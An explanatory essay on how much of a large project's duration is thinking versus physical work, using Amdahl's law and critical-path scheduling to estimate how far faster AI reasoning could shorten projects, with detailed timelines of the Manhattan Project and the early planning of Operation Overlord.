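# Planning time and execution time in large projects and military campaigns, and how much faster thinking could shorten them

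## What counts as planning time, and how its share limits a speed-up

Large undertakings such as dams, new medicines and military campaigns combine planning, in which people work out what to do, with execution, in which they do it. Examples include the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the D-Day landings in Normandy. The balance between planning and execution matters to anyone who wants to finish a project sooner. It also matters in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), because a machine that reasons faster than people would speed up analysis and design but would not, by that alone, make concrete set or ships sail faster. The question is how much sooner a large project would finish if all the thinking in it were instantaneous.

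How much time faster thinking could save depends on how much of a project's duration is thinking, and on whether the rest of the project has to wait for it. A list of dates seldom settles either point, because people also do practical work during what they call "planning" and keep thinking during "execution".

### Four kinds of time

It helps to sort a project's time by what people are doing, or waiting for, at each moment.

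| Kind of time | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | Analysis, design, calculation or drafting, while nobody is waiting for anything physical or institutional | Calculating the loads on a bridge; writing an invasion order |
| Institutional waiting | Approvals, funding, negotiation, consultation or litigation | A public inquiry; a vote on a budget |
| Physical learning | Getting information from the world through surveys, experiments, prototypes or trials | Soil borings; a clinical trial |
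| Physical work | Building, manufacturing, transporting, training or fighting | Pouring a foundation; shipping troops |

Much of the time spent in a design office is not thinking time, although most people would count design as planning. An engineer cannot settle the size of a foundation until a drilling crew has reported on the soil, and faster calculation does not shorten those weeks of waiting. Designers normally make assumptions, check them later and revise. When a tight schedule leaves no room for this, according to the Construction Industry Institute's *Best Practices for Design in Fast-Track Projects*, designers work from incomplete data, and changes often follow late in the project. Further analysis may supply some of the missing data, but some can come only from tests of the ground, a supplier or a client who has not yet decided.

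Execution is mixed too, because it includes thinking time. A construction crew that strikes unexpected rock may stand idle until the engineers have chosen another footing, and an army in the field pauses while its staff rewrites the plan.

Time spent on research is the same mixture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists, among the bottlenecks in AI research, the long time it takes to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. A researcher would call both inventing the change and testing it research. In the terms used here, inventing the change is thinking time and waiting for the training run is physical learning.

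### The speed-up formula

Suppose a project takes a total time T, that a share p of it is thinking, and that each step starts when the one before it ends. Thinking then takes pT and everything else takes (1−p)T. If thinking becomes s times faster and nothing else changes, the new duration is

(1−p)T + pT/s.

Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the factor by which the project shrinks:

speed-up = 1 / ((1−p) + p/s).

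As s grows, p/s falls towards zero, and the factor approaches but never exceeds 1/(1−p). This value is the speed-up limit, the factor by which total duration would shrink if one part took no time and the rest were unchanged.

| Thinking share p | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Limit 1/(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.4 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 3.08 | 3.99 | 4.00 |

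For a ten-year project with a thinking share of 0.4, tenfold faster thinking cuts the duration to 6.4 years, and thousandfold faster thinking cuts it to just over 6. The time saved is pT(1−1/s), so a tenfold acceleration yields 90% of the largest possible saving, whatever the value of p. Unless thinking takes up most of the project, the finishing date therefore depends little on whether a machine thinks ten times or a thousand times faster than an engineer, so measuring the thinking share matters more than measuring the exact acceleration.

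The result is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM who studied how much a machine could gain from many processors working in parallel. In his 1967 paper *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, Amdahl pointed out that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs managed data, and that this "housekeeping" seemed to be inherently sequential. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the housekeeping but was unlikely to cut it to a third. On that basis he put the upper limit at five to seven times the sequential rate. The formula gives nearly the same range, with a limit of 5 if housekeeping is halved to 20% and 7.5 if it is cut to a third, or about 13%.

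Amdahl made his argument in words and figures, and Gustafson (1988) wrote out the formula in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* to object to how people used it. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, he and his colleagues ran three programs on 1,024 processors and reported speed-ups between 1,016 and 1,021. The sequential part of those programs was 0.4 to 0.8%, for which the formula allows speed-ups of only about 110 to 200. The formula assumes that the amount of work stays fixed, but people who get a faster machine usually give it a bigger problem. Gustafson therefore compared the time for the enlarged problem with the time a single processor would have needed for it.

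The same objection applies to projects. Designers with much faster tools might keep the same twelve months and examine a hundred layouts instead of three. The building could be better or cheaper without opening any earlier. If one of the extra layouts were quicker to build, the building could also open earlier than the formula allows, because the formula holds the time for the rest of the project constant.

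Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, applied the same reasoning to software projects, but treated thinking as the part that no tool could shrink. He separated the essential work of devising a program's conceptual structure from the accidental work of expressing it in a programming language. He argued that eliminating the accidental work could not give a tenfold improvement unless it took more than nine-tenths of all effort. Luu, who criticizes the essay in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, identifies this as an Amdahl's-law argument and notes that Brooks took at least half of the complexity in programming to be essential. An essential share of one half limits the gain to a factor of two, so anyone who doubts Brooks's estimate has reason to doubt that limit.

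*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to AI agents. It treats the novel part of a task, which still needs human judgement, as fixed, and assumes that agents speed up only the routine part. If that is right, using a single value of s for all thinking time overstates the speed-up, because some of the thinking would stay at human speed.

The formula extends to several parts, each with its own acceleration. In the form that *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) derives, the total speed-up is

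1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …),

where each w is a part's share of the original time and each s the factor by which that part gets faster. This suits the four kinds of time. Take an invented project with 15% thinking, 20% institutional waiting, 25% physical learning and 40% physical work. Instant thinking alone gives a factor of 1.18. If better analysis also halved the time that went on experiments and surveys, the factor would be 1.38. Much of the disagreement about what faster thinking could achieve concerns those other three values of s, and whether they would really stay at 1.

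### Critical path and overlap

All of this assumes that a project's steps happen one after another. In real projects, many jobs run at once, and a job can take months without delaying anything else.

The standard tool for this problem dates from the late 1950s, when the chemical company du Pont and the computer maker Remington Rand wanted to schedule the building of chemical plants. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, drew each job as an arrow and joined the arrows in the order the jobs had to happen. A job can start only when all the jobs before it have finished. Working forward through the diagram by that rule gives the earliest date for every event, including the end of the project. Working backward from the end gives the latest date each event can happen without delaying completion. If the time available for a job equals its duration, the job is critical,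 and any delay to it delays the project. Other jobs have slack, which schedulers call float.

The critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps, which sets the shortest possible duration of the project. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, uses the same definition in its scheduling guidance, *Ten Best Practices*, and tells auditors to check that a programme has identified its critical path. The path also includes waiting. Kelley and Walker counted the delivery of materials, the arrival of plans and the authorization of funds as jobs, each with its own arrow in the project diagram.

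Only thinking on the critical path therefore counts toward a speed-up. A chain of jobs with a months of thinking and w months of everything else lasts a + w months, and the project lasts as long as its longest chain. If thinking becomes s times faster, each chain shrinks to a/s + w months, and a different chain may become the longest and determine how long the project lasts.

A project can end sooner without any single activity getting shorter if execution starts before planning is finished. This is called overlap, and builders also call it fast-tracking or concurrency. *Fast-track scheduling*, from the Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional body, describes how it works in building. Once the foundation design is ready, the crew starts on the foundations while the designers continue with the later packages.

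Suppose a project's design runs from month 0 to month 12 and its construction runs from month 6 to month 30. If the design were ready at once, construction could start in month 0 and end in month 24. Instant design would therefore save 6 of the 30 months, which puts the limit on the speed-up at 30/24, or 1.25. Design occupies 40% of the calendar, but putting p = 0.4 into the formula gives a limit of 1.67 and a finish in month 18, which is too early because construction takes 24 months. The formula only works if the shares of design and construction add up to 100%, and here they add up to 120% because the two overlap. Speeding up only the second half of the design would save no time, since construction has already begun by then.

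Wang (2026) makes the same point about computer chips in *Between Spark and Silicon*. Wang derives the formula for a sequential process, but warns that real work is not sequential and that generating designs faster may not bring the finishing date forward if the designs were already waiting for a mandatory review or a free slot on a tool.

Even the speed-up of 1.25 is an upper limit, because shortening one chain of tasks can leave another as the longest. Suppose the same project needs a standard generator, which the owner orders in month 0, receives in month 20 and then takes 8 months to install and test. That chain lasts 28 months, which leaves two months of float in the original schedule. With instant design it becomes the longest chain, and the project finishes in month 28 instead of month 24. Kelley and Walker found that whenever they compressed a schedule, more and more jobs became critical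 as the completion date moved earlier.

Overlap also carries a risk of rework, because a crew that builds from unfinished drawings may have to tear something out when the drawings change. Ballesteros-Pérez (2017), in *Modelling the boundaries of project fast-tracking*, treats each overlap as a gamble. Suppose a job due to start on day 10 is moved up to day 6, with a 25% chance that the early start fails and the job has to begin again on day 10. The average start is then day 7. He also cites reviews of large pipeline projects in which fast-tracking during construction doubled the probability of failure and overlapping the engineering work quadrupled the risk. Instant design would remove the reason to overlap, along with any rework it caused, and that saving would be in addition to the six months.

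His model also suggests that overlap is highly unlikely to shorten a schedule by more than a quarter. This result comes from simulated schedules rather than finished projects, but the example above is consistent with it, since overlap cut that project by a sixth, from 36 months to 30.

### Broad and narrow planning shares

The broad planning share is the time before execution begins, divided by total duration. The narrow planning share is only the thinking time that held up everything else, divided by total duration. Only the narrow share can stand for p in the formula.

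In the example, construction begins after six months of a 30-month project, so the broad share is 20%. If the designers spent three of those months calculating and drawing, two waiting for a soil survey and one waiting for a permit, with no overlap, instant thinking would bring the start of construction forward by three months. The narrow share is then 10% and the limit is 1.11. If the site later stood idle for two months while engineers redesigned a joint, those months also count, which raises the narrow share to 5 months in 30, or 17%, and the limit to 1.2. The narrow share can even exceed the broad one. If a project starts with a complete set of drawings, its broad share is close to zero, but its builders may still stop repeatedly to think.

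The broad share is much easier to find than the narrow share, because archives usually record when a government approved a project and when digging began. To find the narrow share, one needs to know what each group was doing and what it was waiting for. Wang asks anyone who measures the effect of faster design tools to record when each task started and ended and what it depended on. Such records exist for few dams or campaigns, so the narrow share of a historical project is usually an estimate.

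Even participants misjudge what holds a project up. Kelley and Walker tested their method on a $10 million chemical plant, alongside du Pont's ordinary scheduling group. They calculated that only seven of 156 deliveries of designs and materials were critical, and three of those seven were missing from the ordinary schedulers' list. So a narrow share based on managers' memory of the bottleneck is somewhat suspect.

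Both shares also depend on the start and end dates chosen. Suppose the first study for a bridge began in 2000, the government authorized the bridge in 2006, construction ran from 2008 to 2012, and workers finished the last approach roads in 2014. Suppose also that thinking delayed the whole project for one year before the authorization and for a year and a half after it.

| Dates chosen | Total | Broad share | Narrow share |
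|---|---|---|---|
| First study to opening, 2000–2012 | 12 years | 67% | 21% |
| Authorization to opening, 2006–2012 | 6 years | 33% | 25% |
| First study to last approach road, 2000–2014 | 14 years | 57% | 18% |

Moving the start from 2000 to 2006 halves the broad share and raises the narrow one, because most of the excluded years were institutional waiting. None of the three choices is wrong, since a minister who has just received a proposal cares about the twelve years and a contractor with a signed authorization cares about the six. But two projects are comparable only if both are measured between similar events. It is easy to start measuring too late. In the chemical-plant test, Kelley and Walker began their analysis once the company had authorized construction funds, when about 30% of the design was already complete. Counting the project from that date would leave out the early design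 work and the wait for the money.

Shares of cost or labour cannot be used as shares of time. Design might account for a tenth of a project's budget but a third of its duration, because a small team of engineers costs far less per month than a thousand workers and their machines. Labour is misleading too, since a hundred analysts working for one month put in as much effort as one analyst working for a hundred months. The notes on Brooks's book posted as *The Mythical Man-Month* (2021) record his view that estimating methods in his own trade, built around cost accounting, confuse effort with progress. His nine-tenths rule also concerns effort, so it limits productivity but does not directly limit how early a project can finish.

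Kelley and Walker calculated that the plant could open two months earlier at no extra cost, and another two months earlier for 1% more in variable direct cost. The increase was so small because only the critical jobs, about 10% of the total, needed hurrying.

### Base rates and reference classes

A measured share describes one finished project. To estimate the share for a new project, a forecaster can start from a base rate, which is the frequency or typical value in a set of past cases called the reference class. If the narrow share in a reference class of comparable dams were typically about 15%, the forecaster might start with a speed-up limit of 1.18 for the next dam and then adjust for whatever is unusual about it.

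When past cases differ widely, averaging their speed-up limits can give a very different result from averaging their shares and then converting that average to a limit. If two projects take equally long and have narrow shares of 10% and 90%, their limits are 1.11 and 10, which average about 5.6. But instant thinking would halve the projects' combined time, a speed-up of 2. Averaging the shares first gives this correct figure, because the average share is 50%.

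Choosing the reference class is harder than doing the arithmetic. An emergency vaccine programme belongs with other vaccine programmes, with wartime and crisis projects, and perhaps with projects that reuse an existing design, and the typical planning share may differ between these classes. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, because the probability of an event can change with how it is classified. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it arises for every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. A forecaster therefore can't avoid the problem by switching methods, and has to argue that thinking will take up a similar share of the critical path in the new project as it did in the old ones.

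## The Manhattan Project: dates of research, design, construction and production

The Manhattan Project was an American programme of the Second World War, and British scientists also worked at its sites. An atomic bomb needed one of two scarce materials: uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form, or plutonium, which forms inside a nuclear reactor. The project separated uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State and designed the bombs at Los Alamos in New Mexico.

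The dates in the table come from the US Department of Energy's official history, Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010). Each phase lasts until the next one begins.

| Phase begins | Opening event | Length | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 1939 | President Roosevelt's new Uranium Committee meets for the first time | 21 months | Small university experiments; reviews |
| 14 July 1941 | American science officials receive the MAUD report, a British study that judged a bomb feasible | 6 months | Another review; reorganization |
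| 19 January 1942 | Roosevelt approves a report on the bomb from Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime science office | 11 months | Laboratory work on several processes; buying materials; choosing sites and contractors |
| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt authorizes full-scale plants | 2 months | Plant design; site preparation |
| 18 February 1943 | Builders break ground for Y-12, a uranium plant at Oak Ridge | 12 months | Construction, with research and design continuing |
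| End of February 1944 | Y-12 has made its first 200 grams of enriched uranium | 17 months | Production and repairs; more construction; bomb design |
| 16 July 1945 | The Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion | | |

The project's start is hard to date. In October 1941, Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to go beyond research and development. Roosevelt's approval in January 1942 was a handwritten note that returned Bush's report with an "OK" and advised him to keep it in his safe. Gosling concludes that no single decision created the project, and that the December 1942 authorization followed from commitments Roosevelt had already made.

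### The broad share from three starting dates

Execution lasted 879 days, or about 29 months, if it began with the Y-12 groundbreaking and ended with the Trinity test. The broad planning share depends on how many of the earlier months count as planning.

| Clock starts | Before groundbreaking | Total | Broad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 1939 (Uranium Committee) | 40.0 months | 68.8 months | 58% |
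| 19 January 1942 (Bush's report) | 13.0 months | 41.9 months | 31% |
| 28 December 1942 (full-scale plants) | 1.7 months | 30.6 months | 6% |

If all the time before groundbreaking had been spent on thinking that held up everything else, and no later work had waited for thinking, these shares would imply speed-up limits of 2.38, 1.45 and 1.06. A speed-up of 2.38 would have produced a bomb in less than half the time, while one of 1.06 would have saved seven weeks.

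The shares differ because each starting date leaves out different work. Counting from December leaves out the choice of processes, main contractors and two of the three sites. Counting from January includes those choices but leaves out the 27 months when the government was still deciding whether a bomb was worth pursuing. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina) points out that the project could rely on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics when it began in 1942. Counting that half-century as planning would raise the broad share to about 95%.

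Ending the count at the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 changes each figure by less than a percentage point. The date chosen for the start of execution matters more. Crews were already preparing the Oak Ridge site in the last quarter of 1942. If execution is counted from 1 October, the first two shares fall to 51% and 20%, and the third falls to zero because site work had begun before Roosevelt authorized the plants.

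### The months before construction

Much of the time between 1939 and 1941 was spent waiting for institutions to act, or learning from experiments at the pace that small budgets allowed. Very little of it was thinking time in the strict sense. In November 1939 the Uranium Committee recommended that the government buy graphite and uranium oxide for experiments, and in February 1940 the government spent its first $6,000. University laboratories did most of the work, mainly with money from private foundations. Between May and November 1941 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the programme three times, because Bush wanted firmer evidence that it could matter in the war.

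In 1942 the project was no longer short of money, but it was short of materials. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the government's account of the project, describes the choice facing the physicists in Chicago who were trying to build the first reactor, then called a pile. They could build one at once to the best available design, or they could first take more accurate measurements and improve their calculations. Smyth had little doubt that building at once was the quicker way to produce plutonium, but the necessary materials did not become available for nearly nine months, so the physicists measured and calculated instead.

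At the end of 1941 the world's supply of good uranium metal was a few grams. Commercial uranium oxide contained 2 to 5% impurities, too much for a chain reaction. In May 1942 a chemical company in St. Louis agreed to purify the oxide on an industrial scale, and it began deliveries in July. By November Westinghouse had delivered more than 6,000 pounds of metal. The National Park Service dates the start of construction on the Chicago pile to 16 November. The pile produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction 16 days later, on 2 December.

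The calculations of 1942 were useful, but most of them had float, because finishing them sooner would not have brought the uranium sooner. Of the 13 months between January 1942 and the Y-12 groundbreaking, the reactor team spent nearly nine waiting for materials. If thinking held up everything else throughout the other four, the narrow share would be, as a rough estimate, 10% of the 42 months to Trinity, which would limit the speed-up to a factor of 1.11. Each month in which later construction had to wait for designers would add 2.4 percentage points to that share.

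Four months probably overestimates the time spent on thinking alone. Officials spent part of 1942 choosing between rival processes, and their choices depended on laboratory results. In May they had no clear favorite among four ways of producing bomb material, so they recommended pursuing all four. In November they dropped one, the centrifuge, because parts of a trial machine kept failing. A review committee then spent two weeks travelling between laboratories in New York, Chicago and Berkeley before it endorsed the plans that went to Roosevelt.

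### Overlap at the three main plants

Brigadier General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took charge in September 1942, accepted a great deal of overlap between research, design and construction. In November his superiors on the Military Policy Committee agreed to skip pilot plants, the small trial versions that manufacturers normally run before building at full scale. According to Gosling, the project froze its plant designs before research on three unproven processes was finished, although everyone recognized that later findings would force changes.

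| Plant | State of the design | Groundbreaking | First operation | First output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 (uranium) | Settled 17 March 1943, then revised repeatedly | 18 February 1943 | Trial runs from October 1943 | 200 grams by the end of February 1944 |
| K-25 (uranium) | No workable barrier, its key component, at the end of 1943 | June 1943 for the power plant, September for the main building | Leak tests in winter 1944–45 | 12 March 1945 |
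| B Reactor (plutonium) | Cooling method chosen in late February 1943 | 27 August 1943 | 26 or 27 September 1944 | First plutonium at Los Alamos on 2 February 1945 |

Y-12 separated uranium with large magnets, using a method that the physicist Ernest Lawrence had developed at Berkeley. Lawrence, the contractors and the Army settled the plant's design after two months of negotiation, 27 days after builders broke ground. For lack of time, they left out improvements that all three could see. In September 1943 Groves decided to double the size of the plant, after Los Alamos warned that a bomb might need three times as much material as previously estimated. In July 1944, with several production units already running, he and the contractors put Lawrence to work on a completely new type of separator. The history from the Army's Office of the Chief of Military History dates both Berkeley's research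 and development and the plant's design and engineering to 1943–1945.

This overlap caused rework. During the first trial runs, from October to December 1943, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed and dirt in the cooling oil shorted the magnet coils. Groves shut the first production unit down on 15 December and sent the coils back to their manufacturer. The second unit started in January and did little better. The first four units first ran together in April 1944, four months late. The equipment for the second stage of separation started in March and worked so badly that engineers had to redesign it completely. A pilot plant might have exposed many of these faults, but building and running one would also have taken time, and Gosling does not estimate which would have been faster.

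K-25 started with even less of its design complete. It pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, and when crews began the main building in September 1943, nobody had made a barrier that was good enough. Groves had just reduced the plant's role from producing fully enriched uranium to supplying partly enriched material for Y-12. At the start of 1944 he ordered a crash programme on the barrier so that the building would not stand idle. K-25 went into production about 17 months after work on the main building began. Developing the barrier required physical learning, because researchers had to make and test samples, although better theory might have reduced the number they needed.

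At Hanford more of the design came before construction. Groves selected the site on 16 January 1943, before his engineers had decided how to cool the reactors. In late February the chemical company DuPont, which was to build the plant, gave up its own helium-cooled design for a water-cooled one from Chicago. Workers broke ground for the B Reactor's water plant on 27 August and started on the reactor in February 1944. Gosling dates the first sustained reaction to 27 September 1944, while the National Park Service dates it to 26 September.

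The B Reactor thus took a little over 20 months from site selection to its first chain reaction, and seven of those months, or 36%, came before groundbreaking. In those seven months, alongside the design work, the Army had to acquire land from owners, some of whom rejected its offers and went to court, and DuPont had to recruit thousands of workers to a remote area and house them. After the first chain reaction, it took another four months to get plutonium to Los Alamos. The reactor lost power within hours of starting, because of an effect nobody had predicted, and recovered only because DuPont's engineers had built in spare capacity over the objections of some scientists. Its first irradiated fuel came out on Christmas Day and had to sit in storage for several weeks before workers could extract the plutonium.

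Plutonium production had a trial plant, the X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, but it ran alongside construction at Hanford. X-10 reached a chain reaction on 4 November 1943, more than two months after ground was broken for Hanford's B Reactor. When the trial plant showed that one of the chemicals chosen for extracting plutonium did not suit a late stage of the process, DuPont was still able to change the corresponding buildings at Hanford.

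### Production and design as causes of delay

Production of bomb material appears to have determined when the bombs were finished. Los Alamos froze the design of its uranium bomb in February 1945. In March, Oak Ridge was sending Los Alamos enough enriched uranium for experiments, but the bomb was not ready until about the beginning of August. Los Alamos approved the design of the plutonium bomb in March, and plutonium began to arrive in quantity in May, about two months before the Trinity test. Little of the wait was for design, but some of it was for chemists and metallurgists to turn the delivered uranium and plutonium into finished metal parts.

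The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Building the Bomb* (2014) likewise describes engineering as harder than theory, and producing enough material as a large part of that engineering. It compares their difficulty rather than their duration, but the dates here suggest that the engineering also took longer. The Soviet programme did not test a bomb until 1949, although spies had passed it information on the American work from 1942.

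Forecasts also became more accurate once the project had committed to particular plants. The MAUD report of July 1941 estimated that a bomb would take about two years, and it took four. In March 1942 Bush thought a bomb was possible in 1944. In December 1942, before construction had begun on any of the main plants, he told Roosevelt that bombs were possible in the first half of 1945 but unlikely sooner. The Trinity test came 16 days after the end of that period. Bush's December forecast may have been lucky, and DuPont had rated the chance of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 as low. But Bush could not have come so close if the remaining scientific problems had taken much longer to solve than he expected.

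Design held up construction in places. Gosling writes that soon after the Y-12 groundbreaking, blueprints could not keep up with construction. Instant drafting would have helped, but it is hard to say how much sooner the bomb would have been ready, because Gosling does not record how long the builders were short of drawings. He names persistent shortages of electronic tubes, generators and other equipment as the most serious threat to the Y-12 deadline. Complete drawings would not have supplied those parts, but they might have let manufacturers start sooner and spared them some of the last-minute changes Gosling describes.

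At Hanford, DuPont stopped work on the buildings for extracting plutonium in the summer of 1943, partly because it lacked final blueprints and partly because it lacked workers. By the end of the year it had dug only two large holes. But the first two buildings were complete by December 1944, when the first irradiated fuel came out of the B Reactor. The missing blueprints therefore seem to have used up slack in the schedule without delaying the plutonium. If the reactor had been ready a few months earlier, they could have delayed it.

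Thinking is more likely to have been a bottleneck in decisions about what to build. In October 1942 the Chicago laboratory had three competing reactor designs and had not agreed on one. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge, was waiting for an exact measurement of how well a chain reaction would sustain itself, while his colleague Leo Szilard complained that the delay was holding up procurement and construction. Groves gave the scientists a week to decide and told them that a wrong decision was better than none. Compton compromised by continuing several lines of work and scheduling the helium-cooled design for full-scale production, but DuPont dropped that design four months later. Faster analysis might have led to the water-cooled design sooner, but people changed their minds partly because of better experimental data from Chicago.

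On 17 July 1944, Los Alamos abandoned the relatively simple type of plutonium bomb it had been preparing, because measurements on plutonium from the X-10 reactor showed that the bomb would not work. The laboratory reorganized around the only remaining type, which was more difficult. This is a clear case of physical learning, since nobody could measure reactor-made plutonium until a reactor had made some. Glenn Seaborg, whose team had discovered plutonium, had already warned that the problem might arise. If the laboratory had given his warning more weight, it could have moved more staff to the harder design before the measurements came in.

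Starting on the harder design earlier might not have led to a much earlier test. The design was ready for approval in March 1945, eight months after the reorganization, but plutonium arrived in quantity only in May, so an earlier start would mostly have lengthened the wait for plutonium. Starting earlier could still have saved some weeks at the end, because Los Alamos had scheduled the test for 4 July and then had to move it to 16 July.

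Groves also reduced his dependence on any one design by funding several routes at once. Ord (2022), studying the bomb's prerequisites, notes that in some areas every step was necessary, while in others more than one route could succeed. When any one of several chains of tasks is enough, the shortest chain sets the finishing date, instead of the longest as in the usual critical path. Uranium and plutonium were alternative routes to a first bomb, and they finished within three weeks of each other. If time spent thinking had delayed only one of them, the project would have lost very little time. Speeding up one route was enough to bring the first bomb forward by several months, but the time had to be saved in that route's own production plants.

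### Cost

By the end of the war the project had spent about $2.2 billion on plants, towns and research. Roughly 4% of its spending up to the end of 1945 went to Los Alamos and a little over 80% to Oak Ridge and Hanford. Funding began to shift towards production in 1942, when Bush assigned about $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget to the Army for process development, materials, engineering and sites, and left about $30 million for university research and pilot-plant studies. By the middle of 1944 the project was spending $100 million a month.

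The split of money differs from the split of time. Bomb design at Los Alamos ran from April 1943 until the test, about 27 of the 42 months after January 1942, so it took roughly 65% of the calendar and 4% of the money. Neither percentage gives the narrow share, because most of the design work ran in parallel with work on the plants. The budget lines also mix thinking with other work. Los Alamos paid for experiments, metalworking and field tests as well as calculation, and the plant budgets paid for large engineering staffs.

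Groves also spent money to save time. When copper ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury for the magnets at Y-12. At Hanford, his officer in charge settled land disputes out of court because trials would have taken longer. A slower project could have built fewer plants and spent a smaller share of its money on production, even if it needed the same amount of thinking.

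### Whether earlier decisions would have brought the bomb forward

Some scientists thought at the time that the government was wasting months. In early 1941 Lawrence campaigned for a faster programme, and Karl Compton, a physicist then helping to direct radar research, warned Bush that the Uranium Committee was moving too slowly and that the British were ahead. Gosling writes that Bush recognized that Lawrence was largely right. Gosling also presents the MAUD report as the turning point in the American effort, although American officials had been in touch with the British committee since the autumn of 1940.

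Faster thinking could most plausibly have shortened this delay, out of all the delays in the project. Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, two refugee physicists in Britain, worked out in 1940 and 1941 that a bomb was feasible, without the purified uranium they would have needed to test the idea. In May 1941 the American reviewers were still discussing bombs based on a type of chain reaction too slow for an effective explosion, and they expected no bomb before 1945. An American group that had the British calculations, or could make them quickly, could have given Bush a convincing case up to a year sooner.

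If Roosevelt had authorized full-scale plants in December 1941 instead of December 1942, the first test would have come less than a year earlier, some time after July 1944, because the project used 1942 to obtain things it lacked. In 1941 it had almost no uranium metal, and Seaborg's team did not isolate a sample of pure plutonium until August 1942. Plants begun a year earlier would have had even less research behind them, and the troubles at Y-12 suggest that some of the year saved would have gone into repairs.

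Earlier funding could have removed part of this obstacle. In November 1939 the Uranium Committee recommended buying 50 tons of uranium oxide, about as much as the Chicago pile contained in December 1942. The oxide on sale in 1939 would have been too impure, and the pile also needed 400 tons of graphite, a hundred times what the committee had requested. But when the project ordered purified oxide in May 1942, the first deliveries took only about two months. A serious purchasing effort in 1940 would probably have produced the first chain reaction several months earlier, mostly through less waiting for institutions to act.

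How much more was possible depends on how complete the science was, and historical accounts differ on this. Martin and Halina argue that physicists had done the hard scientific work before the project began, and that the project needed very little new nuclear physics. If so, an engineering programme could have started soon after the discovery of fission in December 1938. Gosling stresses that many fundamental concepts still lacked laboratory confirmation, and he finds it remarkable that the bomb was ready in time for the war at all. If he is right, a project started in 1940 would have run into unanswered experimental questions quite early. Neither source gives an estimate in months.

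Martin and Halina attribute the project's speed partly to nearly unlimited funds and to fear of a German bomb, and they doubt that a government would spend on that scale in peacetime. The United States did not enter the war until December 1941, so a better technical argument in 1940 would have reached a government that was not yet at war.

Some later decisions were also slow. In the summer of 1942 the project's first Army commander put off buying the Tennessee site pending further study, against the scientists' advice. Groves obtained it within two days of his appointment in September. Officials rejected thermal diffusion, another method of enriching uranium, in 1940 and again in 1942. Groves ordered a thermal diffusion plant in June 1944, after Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, suggested using its output to feed Y-12. The plant was running by March 1945. An earlier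 order might have helped, but the plant could be built so quickly partly because it drew its steam from the K-25 power station, where site preparation had begun only in June 1943.

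## Operation Overlord: planning, preparation and fighting, 1942–1945

Operation Overlord was the American and British invasion of German-occupied north-west Europe and the advance into Germany that followed. It began with the Normandy landings on D-Day, 6 June 1944. The Channel crossing and beach assault were code-named Neptune. In early 1943, many of the ships Overlord needed had not been built and most of its American troops were still in the United States, but it did not depend on a new branch of science, as the atomic bomb had.

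A US Navy history held by the Navy Department Library divides Overlord into phases. Planning began when the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the committee of American and British service heads that directed the war, decided to set up an invasion staff. Preparation began when the Combined Chiefs approved that staff's outline plan. The operation began when the first ships sailed for Normandy.

| Phase | Dates | Length |
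|---|---|---|
| Planning | 22 January to 21 August 1943 | 211 days |
| Preparation | 21 August 1943 to 31 May 1944 | 284 days |
| Operation, to Germany's surrender | 31 May 1944 to 8 May 1945 | 342 days |

### Planning as a share of the total

The Allies had agreed on an invasion nine months before the Navy's starting date. General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, proposed to assemble a million American troops in Britain and invade alongside eighteen British divisions on 1 April 1943. The historian Forrest Pogue, in *Planning Before SHAEF*, dates the British acceptance to 14 April 1942. The build-up of troops and supplies in Britain was code-named Bolero.

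| Clock runs | Total | Share taken by the 211 days of planning | Speed-up limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January 1943 to first sailing | 495 days | 43% | 1.74 |
| 22 January 1943 to Germany's surrender | 837 days | 25% | 1.34 |
| 14 April 1942 to first sailing | 778 days | 27% | 1.37 |

These limits rest on the same unrealistic assumption as the Manhattan Project's, that all planning was thinking that held up everything else.

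The 27% also leaves out the 283 days from April 1942 to January 1943, when other staffs were already planning a cross-Channel attack. If those days count as planning, the share rises to 63%. The start could be dated even earlier, to September 1941, when the head of the British Army asked for a plan to return to the Continent. If only the operation itself counts as execution, planning and preparation together took 495 of the 837 days from January 1943 to Germany's surrender, or 59%.

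Commanders also had to plan during the 342 days of the operation. The 1943 outline plan ended with the armies at the Seine and the Loire, about 50 days after the landing. Its planners expected long pauses between separate, carefully prepared attacks. Gordon Harrison, a US Army historian, notes in *Outline OVERLORD* that they foresaw neither the battle of attrition in Normandy nor the fast pursuit that followed.

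### How the planners spent 211 days

British Lieutenant General Frederick Morgan led the new invasion staff. The Allies had not yet appointed a supreme commander, so Morgan's title was Chief of Staff to the Supreme Allied Commander (designate). He named the staff COSSAC, after the initials of his title. Harrison and Pogue give enough dates to divide the planning phase into parts.

| Dates in 1943 | Length | Main activity |
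|---|---|---|
| 22 January to 17 April | 85 days | The Allies negotiate COSSAC's form and powers; Morgan sets it up |
| 17 April to about 1 June | 45 days | COSSAC organizes itself, works on other tasks and learns what ships and troops it can use |
| About 1 June to 15 July | 44 days | COSSAC writes the outline plan |
| 15 July to 21 August | 37 days | The British and then the Combined Chiefs review the plan |

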